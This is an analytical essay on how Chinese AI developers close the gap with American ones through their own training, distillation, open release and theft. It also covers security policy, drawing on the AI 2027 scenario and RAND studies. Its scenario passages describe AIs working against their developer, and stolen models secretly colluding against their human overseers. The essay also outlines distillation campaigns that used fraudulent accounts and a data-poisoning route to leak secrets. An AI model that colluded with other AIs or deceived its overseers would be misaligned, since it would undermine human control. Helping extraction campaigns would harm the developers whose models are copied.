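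The case supports his view that they would be easy to take. Google has one of the largest security teams in the industry, and it didn't catch Ding until December 2023, some nineteen months after his first upload. He wasn't a trained spy, and he left a trail of files. An engineer who memorised a training method and explained it over dinner would leave no files to show a jury. Convictions for that kind of leak are therefore unlikely even if such leaks are common, so court records are even weaker evidence about how often ideas are stolen than the lack of reported thefts is about weights.

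### The accusations of distillation

The distillation dispute grew out of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, R1 seemed to compete with OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. Many people in Washington wondered whether China had found a much cheaper way to build AI.

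In February 2026 Anthropic offered a different explanation for the progress of Chinese companies, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment methods and other data, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

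The requests went beyond collecting good answers to imitate. DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced them, which created training data for reasoning models. It also had Claude mark answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such marks as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the model being trained learns from Claude's marks on its own answers instead of copying Claude's answers. Anthropic also says that some companies collect large numbers of tasks for this kind of training.

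OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks in the same month. Lawfare mentions an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, a small number compared with the figures for Claude.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, run mainly from China. Kratsios said these campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He said the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American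 networks, which makes the campaigns sound like weight theft. But in the campaigns Anthropic described, the companies obtained their data by asking a commercial product questions under false names.

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies, said the Chinese government was likely aware of what the companies were doing, and listed many of the models the companies had drawn on. The entry for Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, comes from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

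| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What it distilled, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, for its R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, among others |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Claude and Gemini models, for its M2 |
| Alibaba | None reported | Claude models and GPT-5, in late 2025 |
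| StepFun | None reported | Claude and GPT-5 models, for its Step 4 |
| Z.AI | None reported | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 |

The entry for DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and two models on the list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't come out until August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but those two models would still fall outside the period they give. Only a few older GPT-4 models on the list came out early enough that they could have helped with the original R1, so the list doesn't explain the release that alarmed Washington.

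The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and pointed out that American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. The foreign ministry attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance. The Chinese state-run Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objected that the agencies had provided no evidence.

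The ministry's answer is mostly a careful defence of distillation, which would make little sense if no Chinese company engaged in it. The better Chinese objection is that the agencies and the companies making the accusations have published their conclusions without the account data behind them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with the companies they accuse. Still, three competitors and three government agencies have described much the same conduct, and it would be strange for all of them to invent the Chinese companies' fake accounts. It's much less clear how much the conduct achieved.

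### How much does distillation transfer?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation has contributed to these companies' progress. Anthropic attributes their rapid progress "in significant part" to capabilities extracted from American models. The agencies go further and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a spring 2026 Just Security article that favours sanctions, says that the scale and persistence of the campaigns show that distillation is valuable, but that the public record doesn't show how central it is to any one company. Transformer made the same point in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose abilities could come from an unknown mix of distillation and its developers' ingenuity.

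The 16 million exchanges with Claude could matter a great deal, even though they contain little text compared with what a model is trained on. If they average a thousand tokens each, the total for all three companies is 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the nearly 15 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. Most of V3's training text only teaches the model how language and the world generally work. Claude's answers would be used in the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason, write software and use tools, and which need far less data of much higher quality.

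Kimi K3 is a useful case because the dates are so close together. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in early June 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the Commerce Department put it under export controls almost immediately, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Customers were using it again by July, and Moonshot released K3 before the end of that month. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. If so, the data must have gone into the last few weeks of work on a nearly finished model, and Moonshot would already have needed a strong model of its own to use it.

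According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is weak evidence, because companies choose which results to advertise. But a model that beats the one it was distilled from at any task has learned some of that skill elsewhere. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent overlooks this when he says in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) that the Chinese distil American models and so "can never get ahead of us," which would follow if distillation were all they did.

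They also need chips, which distillation doesn't provide. In comments to investors that leaked in July, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He called the problem "basically unsolvable" for now. Kratsios thinks Moonshot almost certainly trained K3 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. If distilling American models could substitute for compute, neither company would have to struggle so much to get chips. Anthropic agrees and argues that collecting and using the models' answers at scale also takes advanced chips.

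Distillation probably saves a competent developer time and money on the late stages of training. The agencies' claim of "significantly shorter AI development timelines" is plausible, but it could mean one month or six. A developer could measure the saving by training the same model with and without the distilled data. Only the companies that made K3 and R1 could do this for those models, and they have no reason to publish the result.

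In October 2026 the security company Xint described a flaw in how OpenAI's systems condense long conversations. The flaw had let researchers move a model's hidden reasoning into other models. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) suggests this could make distillation cheaper.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast about open models

Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that companies would publish only models a couple of years old and that the gap between closed and open models would widen. In May 2026, the AI research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind. Alexander's guess of a year or two, from the time of AI 2027, was also too long. At the rate of improvement that RAND uses, a developer four months behind in methods needs only about 1.4 times as much compute for a given result, compared with eight times as much for a developer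 two years behind.

The lag seems to be similar in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. In September an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China relayed this claim in a report of 20 November, and their Republican chairmen added that anyone can strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

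The chairmen conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds, particularly in cybersecurity. Their example shortens the lead only to five months, which is well within the British range. Their better point is that six months was never safe, because an open model can cross the same dangerous threshold as a leading model before defenders have finished preparing. In August the AI Futures Project still doubted that China had a model as good as Mythos Preview. A month later China apparently had one that was as good at building exploits, though Mythos Preview may well remain ahead at other things.

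These lags are somewhat uncertain. Developers know which tests their models will face and can train for them, so open models may seem closer to the frontier in test scores than they do to users. The true gap is also longer if a company has a much better model that it hasn't released.

Aschenbrenner was right that the leading American companies would keep their best models closed. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes with the Chinese models on price and performance. But he did not foresee how many Chinese companies would publish nearly everything they had. According to the committee, these companies run at a heavy loss, and state investment funds and subsidised compute make up the difference because Beijing wants the world to depend on Chinese AI. Aschenbrenner also concentrated on secret methods and paid little attention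 to the answers that American companies sell to anyone with an account, which a rival could learn from without knowing those methods.

He may still turn out to be right. Liang's shortage of chips looks like an early sign that few developers can afford to stay at the frontier. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

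For now, published models reach people to whom no spy would give stolen weights. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committee cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker didn't have to steal the model, but it's unclear how much it contributed, since criminals were hacking banks long before language models existed.

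### Which route has moved the most?

Open release has spread capability to the most people. A thief gets one copy and has good reason to guard it, while any company, government or criminal with enough chips can run a published model. Open release also extends the effect of distillation, since what one company extracts through fake accounts can benefit many others. Just Security cites an analysis which found that a few companies extract capabilities and other Chinese developers then pick them up through published methods and open weights.

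China's best developers probably came so close to the American ones mainly through their own training, with distillation second. I would not put much weight on that order, since nobody outside the companies can separate the two. There is a decent case for ranking their own training first, because a distiller still has to design and train a strong model, and because the original R1 can't owe much to most of the models on the agencies' list. Leaked secrets may also have contributed without leaving any trace. Weight theft comes last on present evidence, and even a secret theft would be hard to reconcile with how these companies behave.

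This ranking could change quickly if the leading companies stopped selling their best models, because distillation and open release both depend on what others decide to sell or publish. The companies would all have to stop at about the same time. Zhipu matched Mythos Preview at building exploits even though Mythos Preview wasn't available to the public, and the American models Zhipu is accused of distilling, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were on sale. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that a government can bring about such a halt for a while, and Axios expected companies to become more cautious about showing their strongest models.

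In AI 2027, the public can't buy anything close to Agent-2 from another company until July 2027, six months after OpenBrain has it. A rival that distilled those products and stayed four months behind them, as open models do now, would reach Agent-2's level in November, ten months after OpenBrain did. To get there sooner, it would have to build a comparable model itself or steal Agent-2.

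## How much does a stolen model help the thief, and what does the theft do to the race?

A stolen model can make a close rival's research several times faster within a few months, but the model soon becomes outdated and the thief still needs chips. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 cuts China's lag behind OpenBrain from about six months to two. By then, OpenBrain makes up to four years of ordinary research progress in two months, but its managers still think a two-month lead is too short to stop and check whether their newest model is working against them.

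### What the file leaves out

DeepCent gains as many AI workers as its chips can run, but not the material OpenBrain uses to train the model. OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for recordings of people doing long tasks, and it also trains Agent-2 on video games, programming problems, research tasks and text written by other copies of the model. Agent-2's weights contain what it learned, but not the recordings or the tasks. To keep training its copy, DeepCent has to make its own material or steal OpenBrain's separately. It could have Agent-2 write some, as OpenBrain does, but OpenBrain uses three huge data centres for this and two more to update the weights.

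Further training matters because stolen weights lose value quickly. Agent-2 gave OpenBrain a multiplier of 3 in January 2027, and by August OpenBrain's multiplier is 25. A thief that ran the weights without further training could hardly expect more than 3. DeepCent's multiplier is 10 in August, so most of its speed must come from its own further training and from the secrets its spies sent about Agent-3.

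Dean gives both companies' multipliers every four months. The last row below is calculated from his figures, assuming that the multipliers grow at a steady rate between his dates.

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| OpenBrain's divided by DeepCent's | 1.33 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
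| Months since OpenBrain was at DeepCent's multiplier | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

China steals Agent-2 between the first two dates, but the ratio falls only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.25, because OpenBrain has also sped up. DeepCent still gains a lot. It would have made six months of ordinary progress from April to August if it had stayed at 1.5, but it makes about 26 months' worth by rising from 4 to 10. The theft can't account for the whole difference, since DeepCent's own models would have improved too.

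DeepCent's multiplier of 4 in April looks generous, since OpenBrain got only 3 from the same model in January with about twice the compute. More training or the stolen secrets might explain the difference. But if DeepCent also got 3, OpenBrain would be 1.7 times as fast in April, and the ratio of their speeds would have risen after the theft.

Compute matters more later in the year. In March OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold, but research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI. Since so many copies add so little, a company with half as many isn't far behind. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better AI researcher than any human and about 50 times as fast. They speed up research only 50-fold, because there aren't enough chips for all the experiments they could run. Extra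 chips are then worth more than extra researchers, and DeepCent is short of chips.

The growing ratio makes DeepCent look worse off than it is. According to the last row of the table, it stays about two months behind from August to December, while the ratio doubles from 2.5 to 5. If everyone is accelerating, a company with a constant lag looks slower and slower next to the leader.

Sabotage also explains part of the widening. In December, according to Dean, American hackers and their AIs lower DeepCent's multiplier by 40%, while Chinese sabotage lowers OpenBrain's by 5%. Without sabotage on either side, the multipliers would be about 333 and 1,053, and the ratio a bit over 3. Sabotage therefore accounts for more than half of the increase in the ratio after August.

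The stolen model does little to protect DeepCent from this. Dean measures an AI's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted as the time a team of five top professionals would need. Before the theft, OpenBrain's AI can handle tasks 2.5 times as long as DeepCent's AI can. The ratio is 2.4 in April and 50 in December. In his January 2025 poll, Dean asked how big the American advantage would have to be for three months of cyberwar to add a month to the US lead. The average answer was 23-fold.

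Stolen weights can also help a thief who never trains anything. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A spy agency with a copy of the model could look for the same bugs and exploit them until the fixes arrived. The agency would need some chips but no research staff, so even a state far behind the frontier could use the model this way.

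### How two months become four years

At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress each month, so two months at that speed are worth 50 months, or just over four years. That is the upper end, because the multiplier was only 10 in June. If it rose steadily from June to August, the two months were worth about 33 months of ordinary progress, a little under three years.

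In mid-2026, China's DeepCent is six months behind, a gap equal to about nine months of ordinary progress. A year later, after the theft, it is two months behind, but the research gap, measured in months of ordinary progress, has more than tripled.

The multiplier leaves out the half of AI progress that normally comes from more compute, and having AI researchers doesn't make OpenBrain's chips arrive any faster. Counting both halves, a multiplier of 25 makes AI progress about 13 times faster, so two months brings a little over two years of progress at the normal pace.

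Research might also run out of things to find. AI 2027 expects any method to hit diminishing returns eventually. In its example, ordinary researchers would reach a method's limits after five to ten years, while a company with a multiplier of 100 would get there in 18 to 37 days and one with a multiplier of 25 in roughly 10 to 21 weeks. Once the leader had reached the limits, DeepCent could close a gap of several years in a few months. OpenBrain stays ahead in the story because it moves on to a new kind of model, Agent-5, when Agent-4's design is nearly exhausted. The theft doesn't affect whether such successors keep appearing, which is probably the most important unknown in the calculation.

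### "DeepCent is just two months behind"

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, but a lead of one to two months leaves none because both countries would rush through the intelligence explosion. He expects China to skip precautions and America to run similar risks to keep up. He therefore counts the loss of this margin among the worst results of theft, even if America wins narrowly. He also fears that America will reach the edge of superintelligence years before it can protect it from theft, and will then have to either go ahead and let China steal the result or wait for better security and perhaps lose its lead.

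AI 2027 has a version of this choice. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. They want to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a weaker model that people can understand and trust. Managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and "DeepCent is just two months behind." In October the same argument comes up before a new committee of company and government representatives. The alternatives, sabotaging the Chinese project (probably with military strikes) or reaching a last-minute treaty, both seem extreme. The chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring while the work continues at almost full speed.

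The theft affects the race most directly by narrowing DeepCent's lag, which would otherwise have been at least six months. It also makes Chinese infiltration seem an extreme risk, which is one reason OpenBrain lets Agent-4, the model its safety team wants to shut down, run its cybersecurity. And the theft leaves little trust between the governments. By August the White House has plans to seize other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain and has asked the Pentagon how it might bomb China's. China is interested in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

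The story's own numbers weaken the argument against a pause, though nobody in the story does the calculation. If OpenBrain had stopped all research in August, DeepCent would have needed more than three months at its August speed to make up 33 months of progress, or a bit under two if it had sped up the way Dean's table implies. But the safety team wanted to go back to Agent-3, with which OpenBrain had already reached a multiplier of 10 in June. DeepCent was at 10 in August, so OpenBrain would have kept its lead at first and lost it only as DeepCent sped up.

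A two-month lead can be big enough to win a war and still leave too little time for a safety review. OpenBrain needed months of tests to learn Agent-3's strengths and weaknesses, and people take several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. AI can speed up research 25 times without speeding up the people who have to decide whether to trust it.

A longer lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is about six months ahead of DeepCent before the theft and uses that time to build stronger models. According to the AI Futures Project, it uses only 3% of its compute to make its models safe. A short lead doesn't determine the outcome either, since the scenario's two endings branch from the same point, with the same stolen model and the same Chinese lag, and OpenBrain pauses in one of them.

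### Five other plots

The table compares the theft in AI 2027 with five other ways the story could have gone. Two come from existing scenarios, one comes from a policy proposal, and two are changes to AI 2027's plot.

| Plot | Who has a leading model | Is there a lead? | A pause by the leader | A treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theft, as in AI 2027 | OpenBrain, with DeepCent close behind | Two months | Hard to defend | China is interested, America isn't |
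| No theft | OpenBrain | Six months or more over everyone | Easier | China wants one more, America less |
| A second, undetected theft | OpenBrain and DeepCent, later anyone with chips | None, though Washington thinks there is | Easy to order but dangerous | Only after a crisis |
| Steady distillation | American companies, with Chinese ones months behind | A few months for as long as the leaders sell their models | Harder | Possible, with less anger to overcome |
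| Open release | Anyone with enough chips | Only in compute | Achieves little | Needs every country with a lot of compute |
| Open research under a treaty | Several companies in both countries | Much smaller, by agreement | Both countries decide together | Already signed |

If DeepCent hadn't stolen the weights, its best model in August would have been roughly as good as OpenBrain's February model, and probably worse. OpenBrain's research ran at three to four times normal speed in the spring, while DeepCent's own models had brought its research to 1.5 times normal speed in December. Without the theft, OpenBrain's closest rivals would have been the other American companies, about half a year behind. An American president can order those companies to stop but not DeepCent, so the government could have paused frontier development without first making a deal with China.

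A China that is far behind might do something desperate. In AI 2027, Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan when China is only two months behind. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, points out that the leading country may also be tempted to use its advantage before losing it, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted America to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had the bomb. Alexander thinks that, in the best case, fear of a period when one side has such a temporary advantage could lead to a deal.

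Anthropic argues that cooperation with China on AI safety is most likely to succeed when America has a large lead, because America then has more influence. The early nuclear negotiations suggest otherwise. In 1946, when only America had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. A weaker country may want a treaty very much and still reject one that makes its weakness permanent. Anthropic may be right about smaller forms of cooperation, such as sharing methods for testing models. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends both a data centre whose work outsiders can verify, which a treaty would need, and measures to extend the American lead.

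The AI Futures Project's variation shows what an undetected second theft might do. The White House orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, accepting some risk of losing the race, but doesn't know that DeepCent already has a copy. By early November China is ahead for the first time. American intelligence notices that DeepCent's model has improved greatly in under two months but doesn't know why. The President makes OpenBrain sell most of its compute to a competitor, and America narrowly retakes the lead in December. The shutdown would have been reasonable if America had been ahead, but it gives China the lead. If the government had detected the theft, it would probably have kept Agent-4 running, because shutting it down would have left only China with the strongest model.

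In the variation, a treaty follows only after Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the Gulf and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response. For the first few months, the treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute. The AIs that negotiate it secretly divide up outer space among themselves. Kokotajlo doubted the pace and the happy ending, but said that such things happen quite often in the exercises his team runs. The variation makes a treaty after a second theft seem possible but not likely.

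Distillation is slower than theft, but it can continue with each new product, while stolen weights gradually become outdated. In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, distillation helps to keep Chinese companies only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks that if America stopped the distillation and closed the loopholes on chips, America could be 12 to 24 months ahead, and China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for models as good as the American ones of 2028. Anthropic expects a close race to make companies release models sooner, with less testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate them.

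A pause would affect a distiller differently. If the American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would lose a source of training data and have to rely more on their own research. They would slow down, though probably not stop. Distillation is also less likely to start a military crisis than the theft in AI 2027, which leads to cyberattacks and military movements around Taiwan. A government that catches a company with thousands of fake accounts can close the accounts or impose sanctions, and the two countries can keep talking.

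If OpenBrain published Agent-2, America would still have an advantage in compute. In August 2027 its companies have about 70% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%. But OpenBrain could no longer make the world safer by pausing on its own, because every competitor could keep training Agent-2.

A treaty would still have some chance even if millions of people had the weights, because few countries have enough chips to train a successor. In the AI Futures Project's variation, only those countries have to sign. But a treaty couldn't take back the published model. In AI 2027, testers train Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons and find it frighteningly good at helping amateurs design one. The government thinks that terrorists who had the weights might be able to destroy civilisation. A state that stole the model would have a reason to keep it from terrorists.

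In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), China and America deliberately share their research and act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course rather than predicting it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains the central rule that everyone can see every developer's training code, designs and experiments, but the weights stay locked up, even from the researchers. America would give up a large part of its lead. In return, each country could check whether the other had stopped a dangerous line of work, and Beijing would hardly need spies to collect algorithmic secrets.

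This would remove the two-month argument, because a pause would apply to both sides. But the countries would still have to agree on what to pause. In one of the plan's examples, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with an AI that learns on the job, and companies all over the world quickly notice. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute about whether to ban such a discovery. The Planned Obsolescence piece, whose author works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, favours the idea but says the world will most likely have to make do with outside auditors.

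In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, analysts in the late 2020s insist that if America slows down, China will continue its own research and get ahead. A theft makes this argument against slowing down unilaterally more convincing by bringing China closer, but the argument doesn't depend on theft, since people could make it about any capable rival.

### Could the story help to start the race?

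One objection to these scenarios is that they might help cause the race they describe. If American officials expect China to steal their best model, they may hide the research, tighten export controls and refuse to negotiate. China's leaders could take this as proof that America wants to dominate them, and put more money and spies into AI, which would make the American officials feel they had been right. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* supports part of this reasoning. It argues that China's decision to race will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is advancing and how hard it would be to catch up, and that American policy affects the second.

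Policymakers read these scenarios. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read AI 2027, including Vice President Vance. If Washington acts as though China already has a national AI effort like the one in the story, and Beijing only then starts one, it will be hard to tell which government was reacting to the other.

A theft is especially likely to have this effect. If DeepCent had caught up by training its own models, Americans might have concluded that secrecy could not keep them far ahead and that they should negotiate. A theft makes the Chinese success look like a harm that better security would have prevented. It also gives officials something to retaliate for and makes them less willing to believe a Chinese promise.

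The atomic bomb, Aschenbrenner's favourite comparison, shows that a race can go on without a rival. Many of the scientists at Los Alamos joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly everyone else stayed and finished the work.

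There are good replies to the objection. The race ending of AI 2027 doesn't make racing look attractive, since an AI kills nearly everyone, and the same group later recommended a deal with China. The objection applies better to Situational Awareness, which tells America to win. Spying also began before either text was published. Linwei Ding started copying Google's files in 2022, when few people outside the field had heard of large language models. And if the danger is real, keeping quiet about it would leave the companies unprepared.

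Nobody has measured how much these texts have changed what governments do. We know that Vance read AI 2027, but not whether it made him want to race or to negotiate. The objection is plausible, but AI companies and governments would have had strong reasons to compete without the stories. Even Anthropic, which wants America to stay ahead, warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line and a final winner, although it uses the word in the same paper.

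### Would a close rival restrain the leader?

Aschenbrenner assumes that a long lead would make the leader careful, but a government or company with a long lead might instead develop its AI recklessly or use its power against others. The intelligence explosion in AI 2027 takes about a year, so a rival a year behind would still be at the start when the leader finished. Planned Obsolescence warns that when progress speeds up this much, even a small early lead can grow into overwhelming power. On this view, a rival two months behind is a protection against the leader, which is close to Vitalik's argument that defence is hopeless when nobody keeps up with the leader.

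But DeepCent can't do much to restrain OpenBrain, even when it is only two months behind. By December 2027 its AI can handle hacking tasks only a fiftieth as long as OpenBrain's, and it slows OpenBrain's research by just 5%. China's nuclear weapons might restrain America, but China has those with or without Agent-2. A threat would also have to concern something China could observe. Once its last spy is gone, China can't easily tell whether OpenBrain is testing Agent-4 carefully or trusting it with everything.

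In the AI Futures Project's variation, foreign pressure does persuade America to stop. Several governments use Agent-4 and threaten to attack American data centres, and the White House agrees to negotiate. But much of the pressure comes from two dangerous AIs that have turned public opinion against America and want a settlement for their own purposes.

The variation also suggests why a rival that steals its model might be a poor check. Its author expects a close race between several developers to produce a greater variety of models, making both a trustworthy AI and a dangerous one more likely. One American company, Elaris, devotes 7% of its compute to safety and produces a trustworthy model, Elara-3, that helps to expose Agent-4. The author admits to being more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. DeepCent's Deep-1, however, comes from the stolen Agent-2, and when DeepCent tells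 it to study the stolen Agent-4, the two models secretly join forces against the humans. China's leading model is not independent, so the humans in Beijing have no trustworthy AI to warn them. A rival that had trained its own model from the beginning might have made different mistakes.

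## What security policy does the theft plot support, and what does it leave out?

The theft plot makes a good case for protecting model weights much better than companies do now. It makes a weaker case for keeping research methods secret, because methods are harder to protect and keeping them secret disrupts research more. Neither kind of security does much about distillation, open release or a rival that trains its own models. AI 2027 does not present its story as a recommendation, and a later proposal from the same team would secure the weights but publish nearly all the methods.

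### Locking up the weights

Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to work much like a secret military programme. Their data centres, including those that serve customers, would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded as well as the most secure military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, work in the sealed rooms that American officials use for secret documents, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Running any code would require approval from several people, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would keep trying to break in to test the defences.

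Aschenbrenner thinks only a government can secure AGI weights well enough, partly because only a government can vet people thoroughly enough and threaten them with prison for leaking. He cites a security expert who thought China would probably succeed in stealing the weights if it made this its top priority, even if the company had made an all-out effort to protect them. The expert thought it would take something like a government project to bring the chance of theft below 10%. This is one anonymous person's view. Aschenbrenner also admits that the government's record is imperfect, and his examples of successful spying include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the American government.

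RAND's 2024 study is more specific about what each security level requires. At SL3, a company keeps the weights on a few dedicated machines, and staff use the model through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive steps need more than one person's approval, and a well-funded outside team tries to break in. At SL4, the company stops trusting ordinary software and hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights. It builds the upload limit into hardware and encrypts the weights even while the chips are using them. It also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, and nobody may approach them without supervision. The three levels require two, four and eight independent layers of defence, respectively.

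SL5 makes an exception for the copies that serve customers, because a company that sells access to a model can't cut it off from the internet. RAND recommends developing devices that would hold the weights and only answer requests. The fictional OpenBrain has an easier job because it doesn't release Agent-2. A reader who bases security policy on the story could therefore underestimate how hard it is to protect a model that customers use.

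The plot also draws more attention to theft than to sabotage, though AI 2027 contains both. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible government programme, warns that Chinese spies could sabotage American research as well as steal it, and its security plan extends to the energy supply and hardware manufacturing. An attacker who secretly changes a model's weights could do more damage than one who copies them, and an upload limit wouldn't prevent this because the attacker is sending data in, not out.

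### Keeping the methods secret

RAND's later study of algorithmic secrets starts from the security measures for weights and adds more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a method, 38 of them taken from the study of weights. The other six exist mainly because people can pass on an idea by talking about it. A spy might question a former employee, draw a researcher out in conversation, read a screen over someone's shoulder, or watch the office from outside or inside. An attacker could also plant training data that makes a model reveal secrets later.

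The twenty experts in the newer study thought that even an amateur could use several of the methods, such as finding exposed passwords, tricking staff or tampering with free software that the company relies on. In the 2024 study, no method reached a 60% chance of success for amateurs. The scores aren't directly comparable, because experts in the newer study answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and RAND converted the answers to a five-point scale. A high score there means that most of the experts thought the attack was feasible, not that it would usually work.

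The experts considered human spying the most serious threat. Three of the twenty specialised in it, while only one had expertise in AI research. RAND also asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for comments, but the workshop had much more input from experts on how secrets leak than from people who would have to work under the new rules.

RAND mainly recommends dividing the research into compartments, so that each person knows only part of it. The divisions get stricter with each of its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5).

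| Level | How the company divides its secrets | What researchers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted devices, security training and a formal procedure when they leave |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments have code names, access lists and their own secrecy agreements | No personal devices for AI research, no USB sticks, clear desks and software that looks for unusual behaviour |
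| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Checks on the way out, limits on foreign travel, reporting of relationships and review of publications |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on the secrets, government-style vetting and living quarters on site |

The top levels of protection for what researchers know would disrupt daily work more than the equivalent protection for weights. A company can keep a weight file in a locked room and let researchers use it through a narrow interface, but it can't do the same with their knowledge. RAND says the rule against working in several compartments is especially difficult for AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

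Experts with a background in intelligence mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether they were worth the money. RAND doesn't decide which methods deserve protection, but thinks a company could reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods. That looks like a sensible starting point, since ISL2 is cheap and closes gaps that even unskilled thieves can use.

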